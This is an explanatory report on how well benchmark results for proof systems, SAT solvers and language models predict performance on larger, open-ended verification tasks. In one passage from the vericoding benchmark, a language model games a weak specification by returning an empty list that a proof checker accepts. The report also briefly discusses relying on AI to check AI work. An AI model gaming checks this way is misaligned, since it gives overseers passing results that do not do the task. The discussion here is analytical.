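# How well machine reasoning generalises from benchmark tasks to open-ended verification

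## What a benchmark success is taken to show

Automated reasoning is the branch of computer science that builds programs to draw conclusions or check someone else's. It began with programs for formal logic and now includes the large language models behind commercial chatbots, which reason in ordinary prose. Researchers mostly measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. A benchmark might contain several hundred competition mathematics problems and count an answer as correct if it matches the key. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says the classic recipe was a text-only task that a human expert could do in several hours and whose answer was easy to grade. Many such benchmarks no longer tell good systems apart, because the best systems get nearly everything right.

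People usually care about a benchmark result because they want to know whether a system can do some other task. That task is often open-ended, meaning that there is no complete statement, agreed in advance, of what counts as a correct result. Judging whether a long report is sound and deciding whether a piece of software is safe to install are both open-ended. Inferring performance on one task from performance on another can go wrong even when the tasks are similar. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) describe a proving system they built around an off-the-shelf language model. It proved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection drawn from a mathematics competition for undergraduates. Given half an hour for each of 2,000 statements about short programs, it proved 1,054, or 52.7%. The time limit may explain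 part of the drop, but nobody could have predicted the second result from the first.

### Three kinds of reasoner

A logic solver searches for values of a formula's variables that make the formula true. If there are none, it reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. To check a program this way, an engineer writes a formula that means "some input makes this program misbehave", so "unsatisfiable" means that no input does. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) applies the solver Z3 to small programs extracted from trained neural networks, some of which sort. Each input length is checked separately, so showing that a program works on lists of eight items does not show that it works on lists of nine.

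A proof checker mechanically tests every step of a proof written in a formal language and accepts the proof only if each step follows from what came before. It does not find the proof. Ganguly and colleagues use Lean, a formal language for mathematics and programs that has its own proof checker.

Language models will attempt almost anything that can be put into words, including a formal proof, but their answers come with no guarantee of being correct. Recent models owe much of their skill to a kind of training that Toner describes in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. The model tries a problem many times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful lines of thought more likely. This works best where a program can do the grading, which mostly means mathematics and code.

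These reasoners often work in pairs. The generator is a model that produces an answer, proof or program, and the verifier is a model, program or person that judges whether it is correct. In Ganguly and colleagues' system, a language model is the generator and Lean's checker is the verifier.

### A sorting program, tested and proved

A program can sort numbers into ascending order by repeatedly sweeping through the list from left to right and swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order. Each sweep puts the largest number not yet in place where it belongs, so a program set to make nine sweeps can sort any list of up to ten numbers. It would pass ten tests if none of them used a longer list. It would fail on a list of eleven numbers with the smallest at the end, because that number has to move ten places to the left and each sweep moves it only one.

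Testing means running a program on chosen inputs and looking at the outputs, so it doesn't show what the program does on other inputs. A proof can cover every input, but it only shows that the program meets its specification, which is the exact statement of what a program, proof or system is supposed to satisfy. Suppose the specification for a sorting program is that, for every input, each number in the output is at most as large as the number after it. A program that ignores its input and returns the empty list provably meets this specification, because an empty list has no neighbours in the wrong order. The program is useless, but the specification allows it because it doesn't require the output to keep the items in the input.

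*Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) gives the fuller definition. A function *f* is a sorting algorithm if, for every list *l*, *f*(*l*) is in ascending order and is a permutation of *l*, which means that every number occurs equally often in both lists.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. One task was to sort a list and remove the duplicates. The specification required the result to be sorted and to contain a number *x* exactly when *x* is in the input and occurs once in the result. One model wrote a program that returned the empty list, and the proof checker accepted it. Because the empty list contains no numbers, both sides of the "exactly when" are false for every *x*, so the condition holds. The task file also contained a sample input with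 its expected output of six numbers, and a single run on that sample would have exposed the error. Tests and proofs can each catch errors that the other misses.

A specification that requires a sorting program to return the same items in ascending order still leaves out properties a user might want. Cohen and Sakaguchi (2024), in *A bargain for mergesorts*, point out that most verified sorting programs come without a proof of stability, the property that items which count as equal stay in their original order. Without stability, someone who sorts messages by date and then by sender may find that each sender's messages are no longer in date order. The specification also sets no limit on running time. A program that tries every possible order until it finds an ascending one meets both requirements, but twenty different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders.

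TimSort, the default sorting program in Python, Java and Android, also worked in practice without being correct. It runs on billions of devices, according to the computer scientists de Gouw and de Boer, whose group tried to prove it correct in 2013 and failed because it contained an error. TimSort divides a list into stretches that are already in order and keeps a record of their lengths. The memory set aside for the record is enough only if each stretch is longer than the next two together. The program enforced that rule by checking the last three entries, but the group found during the proof attempt that earlier entries could still break it. Some inputs therefore make the record overflow and crash the program. The group fixed the error by checking four entries, and proved the fix correct in more than two million inference steps. Two fixes made without a proof also contained errors. CWI,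 the Dutch institute where de Gouw and de Boer work, reports that an earlier fix was wrong. Java's developers later adjusted some settings instead of adopting the four-entry check, and *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (Auger, Jugé and colleagues, 2018) identifies a further error in that correction.

In ordinary speech, people do not clearly distinguish between solving, testing, proving and verifying. Solving is producing an answer. Testing and proving are two ways of gathering evidence about it. Verifying is judging whether the answer is correct, and a verifier may reach that judgement by testing, proving or just reading carefully.

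### Whether checking is easier than solving

Plans to have machines check machines rely on a widespread belief that checking an answer takes less work than finding one. Factoring is the standard example. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, describes recovering two 1000-digit primes from their product as practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

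Checking a proposed prime factorisation is provably fast, because there are provably fast methods for multiplying numbers and for testing whether a number is prime. Nobody has found a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor large numbers, and nobody has proved that none exists. It is also unknown whether fast solutions exist for every problem in NP, a much larger family in which every correct "yes" comes with short evidence that a program can check quickly. This is the P versus NP question.

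Sorting is a better example, because part of the gap between sorting a list and checking it can be proved. A list of *n* different numbers can be in *n*! orders. Each comparison has two outcomes, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2^*k* orders, and a program that sorts by comparing needs 2^*k* ≥ *n*!. This is the classical counting argument, which Auger and colleagues refine for lists that are already partly in order. Sorting 1,000 numbers therefore takes at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case, while checking that they are in ascending order takes 999.

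Ascending order is only half of the specification, though. The checker must also confirm that the output contains the same items as the input. If it can only compare numbers, it has to work out, in effect, which item went where. By the same counting argument, the number of comparisons then grows like *n* log *n*, as it does for sorting. Checking is again faster than sorting if the sorting program also outputs a record of where it put each item, because the checker can go through the record line by line. Fast checking often depends on the solver supplying evidence designed to make checking easy, with formal proof as the extreme case.

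There is also a general theorem that checking an answer to a yes-or-no question never needs to be harder than solving the problem, because the checker can ignore the answer and solve the problem itself. The theorem does not extend to problems with many acceptable answers. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide, for every submitted program, whether it stops. Similarly, multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to tell whether a large number is the product of exactly two primes. A buyer can respond by sending back any work too obscure to check. This policy works well as long as obscure work looks obscure, but much less well if the supplier has a reason to make bad work look plain.

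Outside mathematics and programming, the assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing it holds only for some tasks. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives Sudoku as a case where it holds. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet that takes one sentence to propose may take years to test. Even a question with a definite answer can be hard to check. Toner's example is whether a certain chemical reaction will produce a certain substance, which somebody has to find out in a laboratory.

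The habit has serious defenders. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike treats it as a working principle. He argues that humans are poor at finding bugs in a large body of code, but can much more easily tell whether something is a bug once a second model points to it. That seems right, but it only gives a way to confirm bugs one at a time. A user who wants to install the software needs to know that no serious bug remains, which is a claim about every input. A single list of eleven numbers is enough to show that the nine-sweep program is wrong, even after any number of successful runs on shorter lists.

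### The inference in four premises

Suppose that a system does well on a benchmark, and that someone concludes it can be trusted to check work that is larger and less well defined. The conclusion needs help from four premises:

1. Gains persist as problems grow.
2. Tasks in use resemble tasks tested.
3. Good solvers are good checkers.
4. What is checked is what matters.

All four are plausible, and any of them could be false without moving the benchmark score by a single point.

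The nine-sweep program is a small counterexample to the idea that gains persist, because it works perfectly up to ten items and fails at eleven. For logic solvers the problem grows more steeply, since each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations that a solver may have to rule out. A language model that reasons in many steps can make a mistake at each one. Ganguly and colleagues sorted their statements by the difficulty of the underlying programming exercise, and their system proved 66.7% of the easy ones and 37.6% of the hard ones.

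It is doubtful that benchmark tasks resemble open-ended ones. Wei observes that virtually all the popular benchmarks of the past decade have answers that everyone agrees on and that a program can check within seconds. Tasks without those features, which this report calls open-ended, seldom become benchmarks. Benchmark graders also usually have an answer key, while users of a system do not. Prior exposure to solutions can also raise a score, and Ganguly and colleagues cannot rule out that their model saw informal solutions to some of the competition problems during training. None of this shows that skill fails to carry over. Toner sees clear signs of some spillover from mathematics and code to other work and expects more, but stresses that researchers cannot predict how far it will go.

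Success at solving problems is naturally taken as a sign of skill at checking solutions, and among language models the two do tend to go together. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found this across fifteen models in *Variation in Verification*, but the link changed with the difficulty of the problem, and the mistakes of stronger generators were harder to catch. The two abilities can also exist separately, since a proof checker checks superbly but solves nothing. A verifier can accept wrong answers or reject right ones, and a score for solving measures neither kind of error.

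A program can pass a benchmark's checks without doing what matters, because the specification may be too weak. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that roughly 9% of the specifications had this problem. Ganguly and colleagues describe a theorem they proved about a program that sorts the even and odd positions of a list separately. They note that the theorem "does not claim that the output is sorted". It establishes only that the program finishes without error and returns a list of the right length. A specification can also be too strict. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) includes one for searching a sorted list that rejects a valid input because the number 20 appears in it three times. Open-ended tasks have no full specification to check against.

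This matters more the more checking people intend to delegate to machines. In the essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the writer traces a disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to how easy verification is. If checking is generally easy, then delegating work to AI systems is basically viable, because someone can inspect the results and reject the bad parts. If checking is often hard, bad work gets through, and having a second machine approve the first one's output helps only to the extent that the second can tell good work from bad.

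## Whether speedups on small logic problems carry over to large ones

Logic solvers are good for testing whether speedups persist as problems grow, because their speed is easy to measure and a separate program can check their answers. Tools that verify neural networks or automate proofs about software rely on solvers for much of their work, so a faster solver may let these tools handle larger systems.

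The basic problem for logic solvers is satisfiability, or SAT, which means finding values that make a formula true or showing that there are none. A SAT formula is a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause is a set of alternatives, such as "*a* is true or *b* is false", and at least one of them must hold.

### How a modern solver searches

Suppose a computer has to decide which software packages to install. Among many other rules, package R needs T, P and R together need S, and S clashes with T. Each rule becomes a clause. For example, "R needs T" becomes "R is false or T is true". A modern solver repeats four steps:

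1. **Guess.** The solver picks a variable and gives it a value. Say it guesses that P is true and then that Q is true, and neither guess forces anything else. Then it guesses that R is true.
2. **Propagate.** It works out what the guesses force. R needs T, so T is true. P and R together need S, so S is true.
3. **Learn from the conflict.** S clashes with T. The solver traces the clash back and finds that P and R were enough to cause it, while Q played no part. It adds a new clause, "P is false or R is false", and jumps back to just after the guess about P. The new clause now forces R to be false.
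4. **Restart.** Every so often the solver drops all its guesses and begins again, but keeps the clauses it has learned.

The new clause rules out a quarter of all possible assignments, whatever values the other variables have. If the solver reaches a conflict that doesn't depend on any guess, the formula is unsatisfiable.

*Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2025) explains that too many learned clauses slow down propagation and fill the memory, so the solver has to delete some. It uses heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose which clauses to delete, which variable to guess next and when to restart. A good heuristic can save a lot of time, and if the code is correct, the choice of heuristic never changes the answer.

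### Two kinds of speedup

Suppose a solver takes 2^(*n*/20) steps on a formula with *n* variables, so its running time doubles with every 20 extra variables. Making it ten times faster, for example with a better computer, is a constant-factor speedup. The solver can then handle about 66 more variables in the same time, because 2^(66/20) is about 10. The gain is the same whether its previous limit was 100 variables or 1,000.

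Suppose a solver's running time doubles with every 20 variables. One change makes the solver ten times faster at every size. Another change, a new heuristic, makes the time double only every 25 variables, which speeds the solver up by a factor of 2^(*n*/100). That factor is only 2 at 100 variables but 16 at 400. On a benchmark of 100-variable formulas, the solver with the first change would be five times faster than the one with the heuristic, but above about 332 variables the heuristic would be faster. A benchmark with formulas of only one size can't show which kind of speedup a solver has.

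A slower growth rate can also make almost no practical difference. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the textbook method takes time proportional to *n*² for a list of *n* numbers. For decades researchers could improve on this only by small factors. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered the exponent from 2 to 1.9992, using an algorithm that the AI model Claude discovered. If we ignore constants, this reduces the time by a factor of *n*^0.0008. That is about 2% for a list of a billion numbers, and halving the time would require a list of about 10^376 numbers. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, give a simpler argument with an even smaller gain.

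The theoretical importance is much greater, partly because this speedup provably carries over to other problems. Researchers had already shown how to turn a fast method for one problem into fast methods for others, so the same algorithm also speeds up, for example, finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. It does not speed up SAT. Alman and Vassilevska Williams note that when clauses can be of any length, no known method is guaranteed to solve SAT in even 1.99999^*n* steps, which is barely better than trying all 2^*n* combinations of values. By contrast, the heuristics in SAT solvers save a lot of time on real formulas, but without a comparable guarantee about larger ones.

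### Why size is a poor guide to difficulty

Real formulas often break the worked example's assumption that more variables mean more work. Sun and colleagues used 20 formulas about the safety of a data structure called a hash table, which average 11.7 million variables. The classic solver MiniSat solved all of them, in about a minute and a half each. Another 20 formulas, about assigning a processor's registers, average 381 variables, but MiniSat solved only 3 of them within 5,000 seconds.

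Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues (2017), in *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance*, tried to predict how long a prize-winning solver would take on about 7,000 formulas. Models based on the numbers of variables and clauses explained 3% of the variation in the logarithm of solving time across 1,237 formulas from many practical applications, but 84% across 4,968 formulas that all came from one software-testing tool. So size can be a good guide to difficulty among formulas of the same kind, but a very poor one across different kinds.

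Industrial and random formulas are an extreme example of problems that differ in kind. Ansótegui, Bonet and colleagues (2016), in *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances*, drew each formula as a network, with a point for each variable and a link between any two variables that share a clause. They then looked for communities, or groups of variables with many links to each other and few to the rest. They measured how clear the grouping was by its modularity, which is the share of links inside groups minus the share expected in a random network whose points have the same numbers of links. Most industrial families from the 2013 SAT Competition, an annual contest between solvers, had a modularity of around 0.8, while random formulas with 4.25 clauses per variable, the ratio at which they are hardest, had a modularity between 0.15 and 0.19.

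If a formula's 300 variables fell into ten completely separate groups of 30, a solver could handle one group at a time and try at most about 10 billion combinations in total, compared with about 10^90 without the groups. The groups in industrial formulas have some links between them, so the real saving is smaller. Random formulas have little of this grouping for a heuristic to exploit, so a speedup on one class of formula need not carry over to the other.

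Community structure is only part of the explanation, though. Zulkoski and colleagues found the same contrast in modularity, but adding modularity and the number of communities to their model raised the share of variation it explained on application formulas to only 6%. Nobody can yet examine an industrial formula and reliably predict how hard it will be to solve.

Theory also limits how reliable a fast heuristic can be. Hemaspaandra and Williams (2012), in *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms*, explain that unless P equals NP, the number of inputs on which it fails cannot stay below any fixed polynomial in the input length. This also applies to a heuristic that answers "don't know" instead of guessing. But the number of possible inputs grows exponentially, so the failures could still be a tiny share of them, and the theorem doesn't settle whether users will ever encounter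 one.

### Old solvers on new computers

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) separated software progress from hardware progress. They ran three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas.

| Formulas solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
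| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 37 to 73 | 71 to 93 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 77 to 106 | 188 to 195 |

New software on the old computer did slightly better than old software on the new one, and new software on the new computer did far better than either. A faster computer gives a roughly constant-factor speedup, and how much this helped depended on the solver. Grasp, a solver from 1996, solved 73 formulas on the old computer and 76 on the new one.

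Fichte and colleagues also tested solvers that Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style. A solver that learns clauses solved 31 formulas on the old machine and 98 on the new one, while one that doesn't went from 6 to 4. Simplifying the formulas beforehand also helped, raising the score of the solver without clause learning from 4 to 45 on the new machine.

The experiment is weaker evidence about large formulas. Fichte and colleagues wanted formulas that old solvers had some chance of solving, and they did not use more recent competition sets because some of those formulas were too large to run on the 1999 computer. The best combination also solved nearly all 200 formulas, so the experiment shows little about how far the improvement extends.

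More recent results suggest that extra hardware alone helps little on the hardest problems. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) reports that its solver Mallob solved 300 formulas in the 2026 SAT Competition with 32 processor cores and 1,000 seconds per formula, and 301 with 800 cores and 200 seconds. The second setup had five times as much total computing but only a fifth of the time. The best single-core solver, which had 5,000 seconds per formula, solved 276.

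### Heuristics that AI systems write or learn

Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite the heuristics of a solver based on MiniSat, separately for each of 11 families of formulas. They ran up to 50 rounds of changes per family and kept a change if the solver's score on that family did not get worse. The score was the average solving time, with each unsolved formula counted as 10,000 seconds. It improved by more than 40% overall. On the register formulas, the number solved rose from about 6 to 18 out of 20.

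Those results come from the same formulas that guided the rewriting, so Sun and colleagues also tried new formulas from five of the families, and the gains persisted. The number solved rose from 92 to 100 out of 100 new formulas about finding a round trip through a network, and from 41 to 54 out of 100 new formulas about networks of conflicting arguments.

When solvers tuned for one family of formulas were used on another, the gains mostly disappeared or turned into losses. One family encodes the problem of scheduling golfers so that no two play in the same group twice. The original solver solved about 5 of that family's 20 formulas, while eight of the ten solvers that the language model had tuned for other families solved none. Sun and colleagues expected this, since they aimed to produce specialised solvers. They do not report how the gains change with formula size.

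Rewriting a solver could also introduce errors, but errors in SAT solvers are unusually easy to catch. Sun and colleagues substituted every satisfying assignment back into the original formula. For every unsatisfiable result, they required a proof and checked it with a separate program. They discarded any solver that failed either check.

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes AI agents that rewrote entire solvers. The agents started from five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition and got performance feedback only from that year's formulas. Some of the resulting solvers outperformed the winners of the 2025 competition. This is good evidence that AI-written improvements can carry over to a new benchmark, but the formulas in a new competition set are not necessarily larger.

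Harder formulas are not necessarily larger. *Learning How to Cube* (Erata, Kouteili and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model that learned to split difficult formulas into pieces. The model chooses a variable, creating one piece where that variable is true and another where it is false. An ordinary solver then spends five seconds on each piece, and the model splits any piece that remains unsolved.

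An ordinary solver could finish most of the training formulas in under 0.4 seconds. The 100 test formulas were new and much harder, and an ordinary solver left 34 of them unsolved after 24 hours. With one attempt at each, the trained model solved 46 and the best hand-made rule solved 52. With five attempts, each solved 53. The model therefore still worked on much harder formulas, but it didn't beat the hand-made rule.

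The training and test formulas had the same limit of 600 variables and 1,000 clauses, because each formula had to fit into the text that the model can read at once. For comparison, the hash-table formulas average 54 million clauses. Erata and colleagues say that the large, hard formulas for which splitting is most valuable remain untested.

### Tests on formulas larger than those in training

There is little direct evidence on the effect of problem size. Two studies from 2026 applied learned heuristics to formulas larger than those used in training, and their results differ.

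*Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers* (2026) describes a neural network that suggests an initial order for a solver to guess variables in. Trained on random formulas with 20 to 40 variables, the network sometimes cut solving time by more than half on formulas with up to 200 variables. It gave noticeable speedups on formulas five to ten times larger than those in training, but the gains shrank rapidly beyond that. In a second experiment, the network was trained on 14,000 formulas of many kinds and made no clear difference on the harder ones. One plausible reason is that the network sets only the starting order. Modern solvers revise that order as they meet conflicts, so a good start probably matters less in a long search.

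*SAT-ACT* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for models that also help a solver choose which variable to guess. Applied unchanged to substantially larger formulas, the trained models reduced the number of conflicts by 28% on one family and by less on a second. Fewer conflicts usually mean a shorter search, but running the model also takes time.

A 28% reduction at one larger size could come from either kind of speedup. If it is a constant factor and running time also falls by 28%, the solver could handle about ten more variables in the same time, given the growth rate of 2^(*n*/20).

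## How accuracy changes as problems get longer and harder

A language model given too long a problem usually answers anyway, and the answer is more likely to be wrong, whereas a logic solver given too large a formula runs out of time and visibly fails. So for language models, the premise that gains persist as problems grow is mainly about accuracy. Researchers test this premise with problems that a program can generate at any size and grade automatically.

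### Three kinds of difficulty

One problem can be harder than another because it needs more steps of a known kind, combines known steps in a new way, or needs a new kind of step. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the mathematics benchmark *OMEGA* around this distinction, which they adapted from Margaret Boden's work on creativity.

Counting the rectangles inside a regular dodecagon uses the same method as counting those inside a regular octagon but takes more steps. A question about the greatest common divisor of two polynomials combines the separate skills of finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial.

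As an example of a new kind of step, suppose a student has to count the different five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. Going through the cases by the number of c's works well enough. Now suppose the words have *n* letters and there are *n* − 1 copies of each of three letters. The number of cases grows with *n*, but there is a shortcut. Unlimited copies would give 3^*n* words, and only the three that repeat a single letter throughout need more than *n* − 1 copies of a letter, so the answer is 3^*n* − 3.

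Whether a step counts as known depends on the model's training data. Outsiders rarely know what that data contains, so it is hard to say which kind of difficulty caused a commercial model to fail.

### How errors compound

The simplest account of why longer problems are harder assumes that a model gets each step right with the same probability *p*, that its errors are independent, and that it never corrects one. An *n*-step solution is then completely right with probability *p*^*n*. At 99% per step, a 10-step solution succeeds 90% of the time, a 100-step solution 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step solution about once in 23,000 attempts.

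*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to show that the success rate falls to a given level *s* after ln *s* / ln *p* steps. A model that is 99% accurate per step solves half of all 69-step problems, and one that is 99.5% accurate solves half of all 138-step problems. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length. On a benchmark of 200 one-step questions, the same improvement would add only one correct answer, so a benchmark of short problems can seem nearly solved while models are still getting much better at long ones.

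Solving half of the problems is a low standard for anyone who relies on the answers. To get 99% of 100-step problems right, a model could make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

### Why real errors behave differently

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested three models from 2025 on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list or adding long numbers, using about 200,000 prompts. The formula for independent errors did not fit the results well. They propose instead that small inaccuracies in how a model picks out the relevant parts of its text build up over the task, and that the answer goes wrong once their total crosses a threshold.

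Their formula has two adjustable numbers, the noise and the number of directions an error can take. With two directions, it gives an accuracy of 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)), where *c* is the task length and *r* is the noise. The table compares this with the accuracy expected if errors were independent, with the noise set so that both are 50% at 69 steps.

| Length of task | Independent errors | Accumulating noise |
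|---|---|---|
| 23 steps | 79% | 99.8% |
| 69 steps | 50% | 50% |
| 138 steps | 25% | 16% |

If noise accumulates like this, accuracy stays near 100% on short tasks and then drops steeply. Somebody who tested the model only up to 23 steps would have no warning of the drop. Raju and Netrapalli found that the formula fit well on most of their tasks but failed completely in one case.

Models can also fail by guessing instead of calculating. Sun, Hu and colleagues examined the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to questions about the rank of a matrix, which a standard procedure can compute. As the matrices grew, calculation fell from roughly 65% of the model's reasoning to below 40%, and guesses about the answer replaced it. The remaining calculations became more accurate.

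The compounding model also leaves out correction. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny neural network to solve hard Sudoku puzzles by crossing out digits and to flag any grid that had become contradictory. When it flags one, the search restarts from the original puzzle. The network solved 99.999% of 422,786 test puzzles and gave four wrong answers in 1.27 million evaluations. When it couldn't find a solution, it almost always gave no answer.

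Sudoku is a favourable case for self-correction, because a wrong digit eventually produces a contradiction. Correction is less dependable when a model reasons in prose. At OMEGA's lowest difficulty level, DeepSeek-R1 had first found the right answer and then replaced it in about 38% of the problems it got wrong. That figure covers only the wrong answers, so it doesn't show that correction does more harm than good overall.

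### Training on easy problems and testing on harder ones

Sun, Hu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to control what counted as familiar. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program grades the model's attempts, with 1,000 training problems in each experiment.

For problems with more steps, *OMEGA* trained the model on difficulty levels 1 and 2 and tested it on level 3. In a summary with the same title, co-author Dziri (2025) reports average gains of 38 percentage points on the familiar levels and 19 on the harder one. The model did best on logic puzzles, where it started at 30% and gained 61 points on the familiar levels and 53 on the harder level. It did much worse on greatest common divisors, where accuracy on level 5 stayed at 3% even after training on levels 1 to 4.

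Training often brought the separate skills to a high level, but accuracy on problems that required a new combination of two skills improved less, typically by about six points or not at all. It didn't improve on problems combining greatest common divisors with polynomial roots. Two of the best-matched pairs of skills gained 7.5 and 15 points, so some transfer is possible.

Accuracy on problems that needed a new method mostly stayed near zero. It rose ten points on one type, but the model was still using the old method, on variants easy enough for that method to work. On matrix rank problems that needed a new method, training lowered accuracy from 70% to about 40%. All of these findings come from small models trained briefly, so the order of the three results is more informative than their size.

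In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a separate copy of a model on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH, a widely used collection of competition problems. Copies trained on hard problems did well on easy ones, but copies trained on easy problems did poorly on hard ones. Their average scores over all five levels were nearly identical, so comparing overall scores would not reveal this difference.

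Difficulty also depends on which model is attempting the problem. For *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) started from 53,682 problems in ordinary school-level competition mathematics. They kept 181 that at least one of a group of small open models had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. Of these, 41 were unsolved by all the models in the group that researchers commonly use as a starting point for training. But at least one of two stronger models, o4-mini-high and GPT-5-Mini, had answered each of the 181 correctly within two attempts. These results show that 1,024 failures by one model are little evidence that a stronger one will find the problem hard. Because the researchers chose problems that showed this contrast, the collection doesn't show how common such problems are.

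Accuracy can vary a lot even when difficulty stays the same. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked models how many sisters Alice's brother has, given that Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters. The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They changed only the two numbers and asked each version at least 30 times. GPT-4 answered one version correctly almost every time and another almost never. The models did not have this problem with control questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has, so the errors did not come from misreading the text or adding incorrectly.

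Reasoning models were more accurate on average, but their accuracy still varied a lot between versions of the same problem. The models in the study are now old, and it doesn't show that current ones make this mistake. Its design is still useful because a test with only one version of each problem can't distinguish a model that can apply the method from one that happens to get the right answer for those numbers.

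### Looking ahead in a network

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, varied the number of steps more systematically. They gave models a list of one-way connections between numbered points and asked for a path from one point to another. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of rounds of exploring outward from the start needed to know which first step is right. If only one connection leaves the start, the lookahead is 1, however long the path is.

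On the hard part of an existing benchmark for such problems, the reasoning model o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 96%. But the benchmark's networks, though large, had an average lookahead below 2. Rameshkumar and colleagues generated networks with lookaheads from 2 to 800. As lookahead increased, every model's accuracy eventually dropped abruptly and ended at or near zero. For the reasoning models, the drop came at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200, and earlier when more connections left the start.

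They then turned the same networks into ordinary sentences of the form "if someone is A, then they are B", and asked only for the next step of a proof. The drop in accuracy now came at a lookahead of about 16 to 32. Accuracy settled at about one half with two possible next steps and about one quarter with four, which is what guessing would give.

The reasoning models rarely reached their output limits, so a shortage of space doesn't explain the drop. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 failed attempts in which DeepSeek-R1 had reported that no path existed. In 15 of them, it had overlooked a connection that was in the list. Its reasoning after that point was consistent but followed the wrong branch. The models also failed at large depths in networks without branches, except when the list gave the connections in the order of the path, where they were almost perfect. This suggests that much of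 the difficulty lies in repeatedly finding the right item in a long text, which fits the idea of accumulating noise.

Whether such lengths matter in practice depends on the application. In several large real networks of facts, 99% of pairs of points have a lookahead of at most about 100. In NaturalProofs, a collection of mathematical proofs, about half of the proofs are longer than 16 lines and a quarter are longer than 32. Line count only roughly approximates lookahead, but by that measure many ordinary proofs fall in the range where the 2025 models were failing.

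### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

The best-known experiment on problem size is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be made any size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

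Shojaee and colleagues found that accuracy fell to about zero beyond a certain puzzle size, which differed between models and puzzles. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks, which takes 31 moves, and began to fail at eight disks, which takes 255. But it failed River Crossing with as few as three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Putting the complete solution procedure into the prompt made little difference. The researchers concluded that the models lack general reasoning skills beyond a certain complexity.

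Within days, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the models' failures were mostly due to the experiment's design. Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The paper objected that some Tower of Hanoi answers were too long for the models' output limit. At about ten tokens (fragments of words) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13, and some models cut their answers short with a remark that the pattern continues. It also objected that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, so the models had scored zero on impossible puzzles. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always got it right in a small number of trials.

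The objection that some River Crossing puzzles are impossible is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles from a revised version of their paper, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But output limits can't explain failures at eight disks, where the full answer needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that these failures come well before the limit and suggests that models wrongly estimate how much they can output. Shojaee and colleagues reply that with eight disks the first error typically comes around move 40, long before the end of the solution.

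An error around move 40 is also evidence against the simplest compounding model, which assumes that every move is equally likely to be wrong. Under that assumption, the error rate would be about 2.5% per move, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would solve the five-disk puzzle less than half the time. It solved that puzzle almost perfectly, so individual moves must become less reliable as the puzzle grows.

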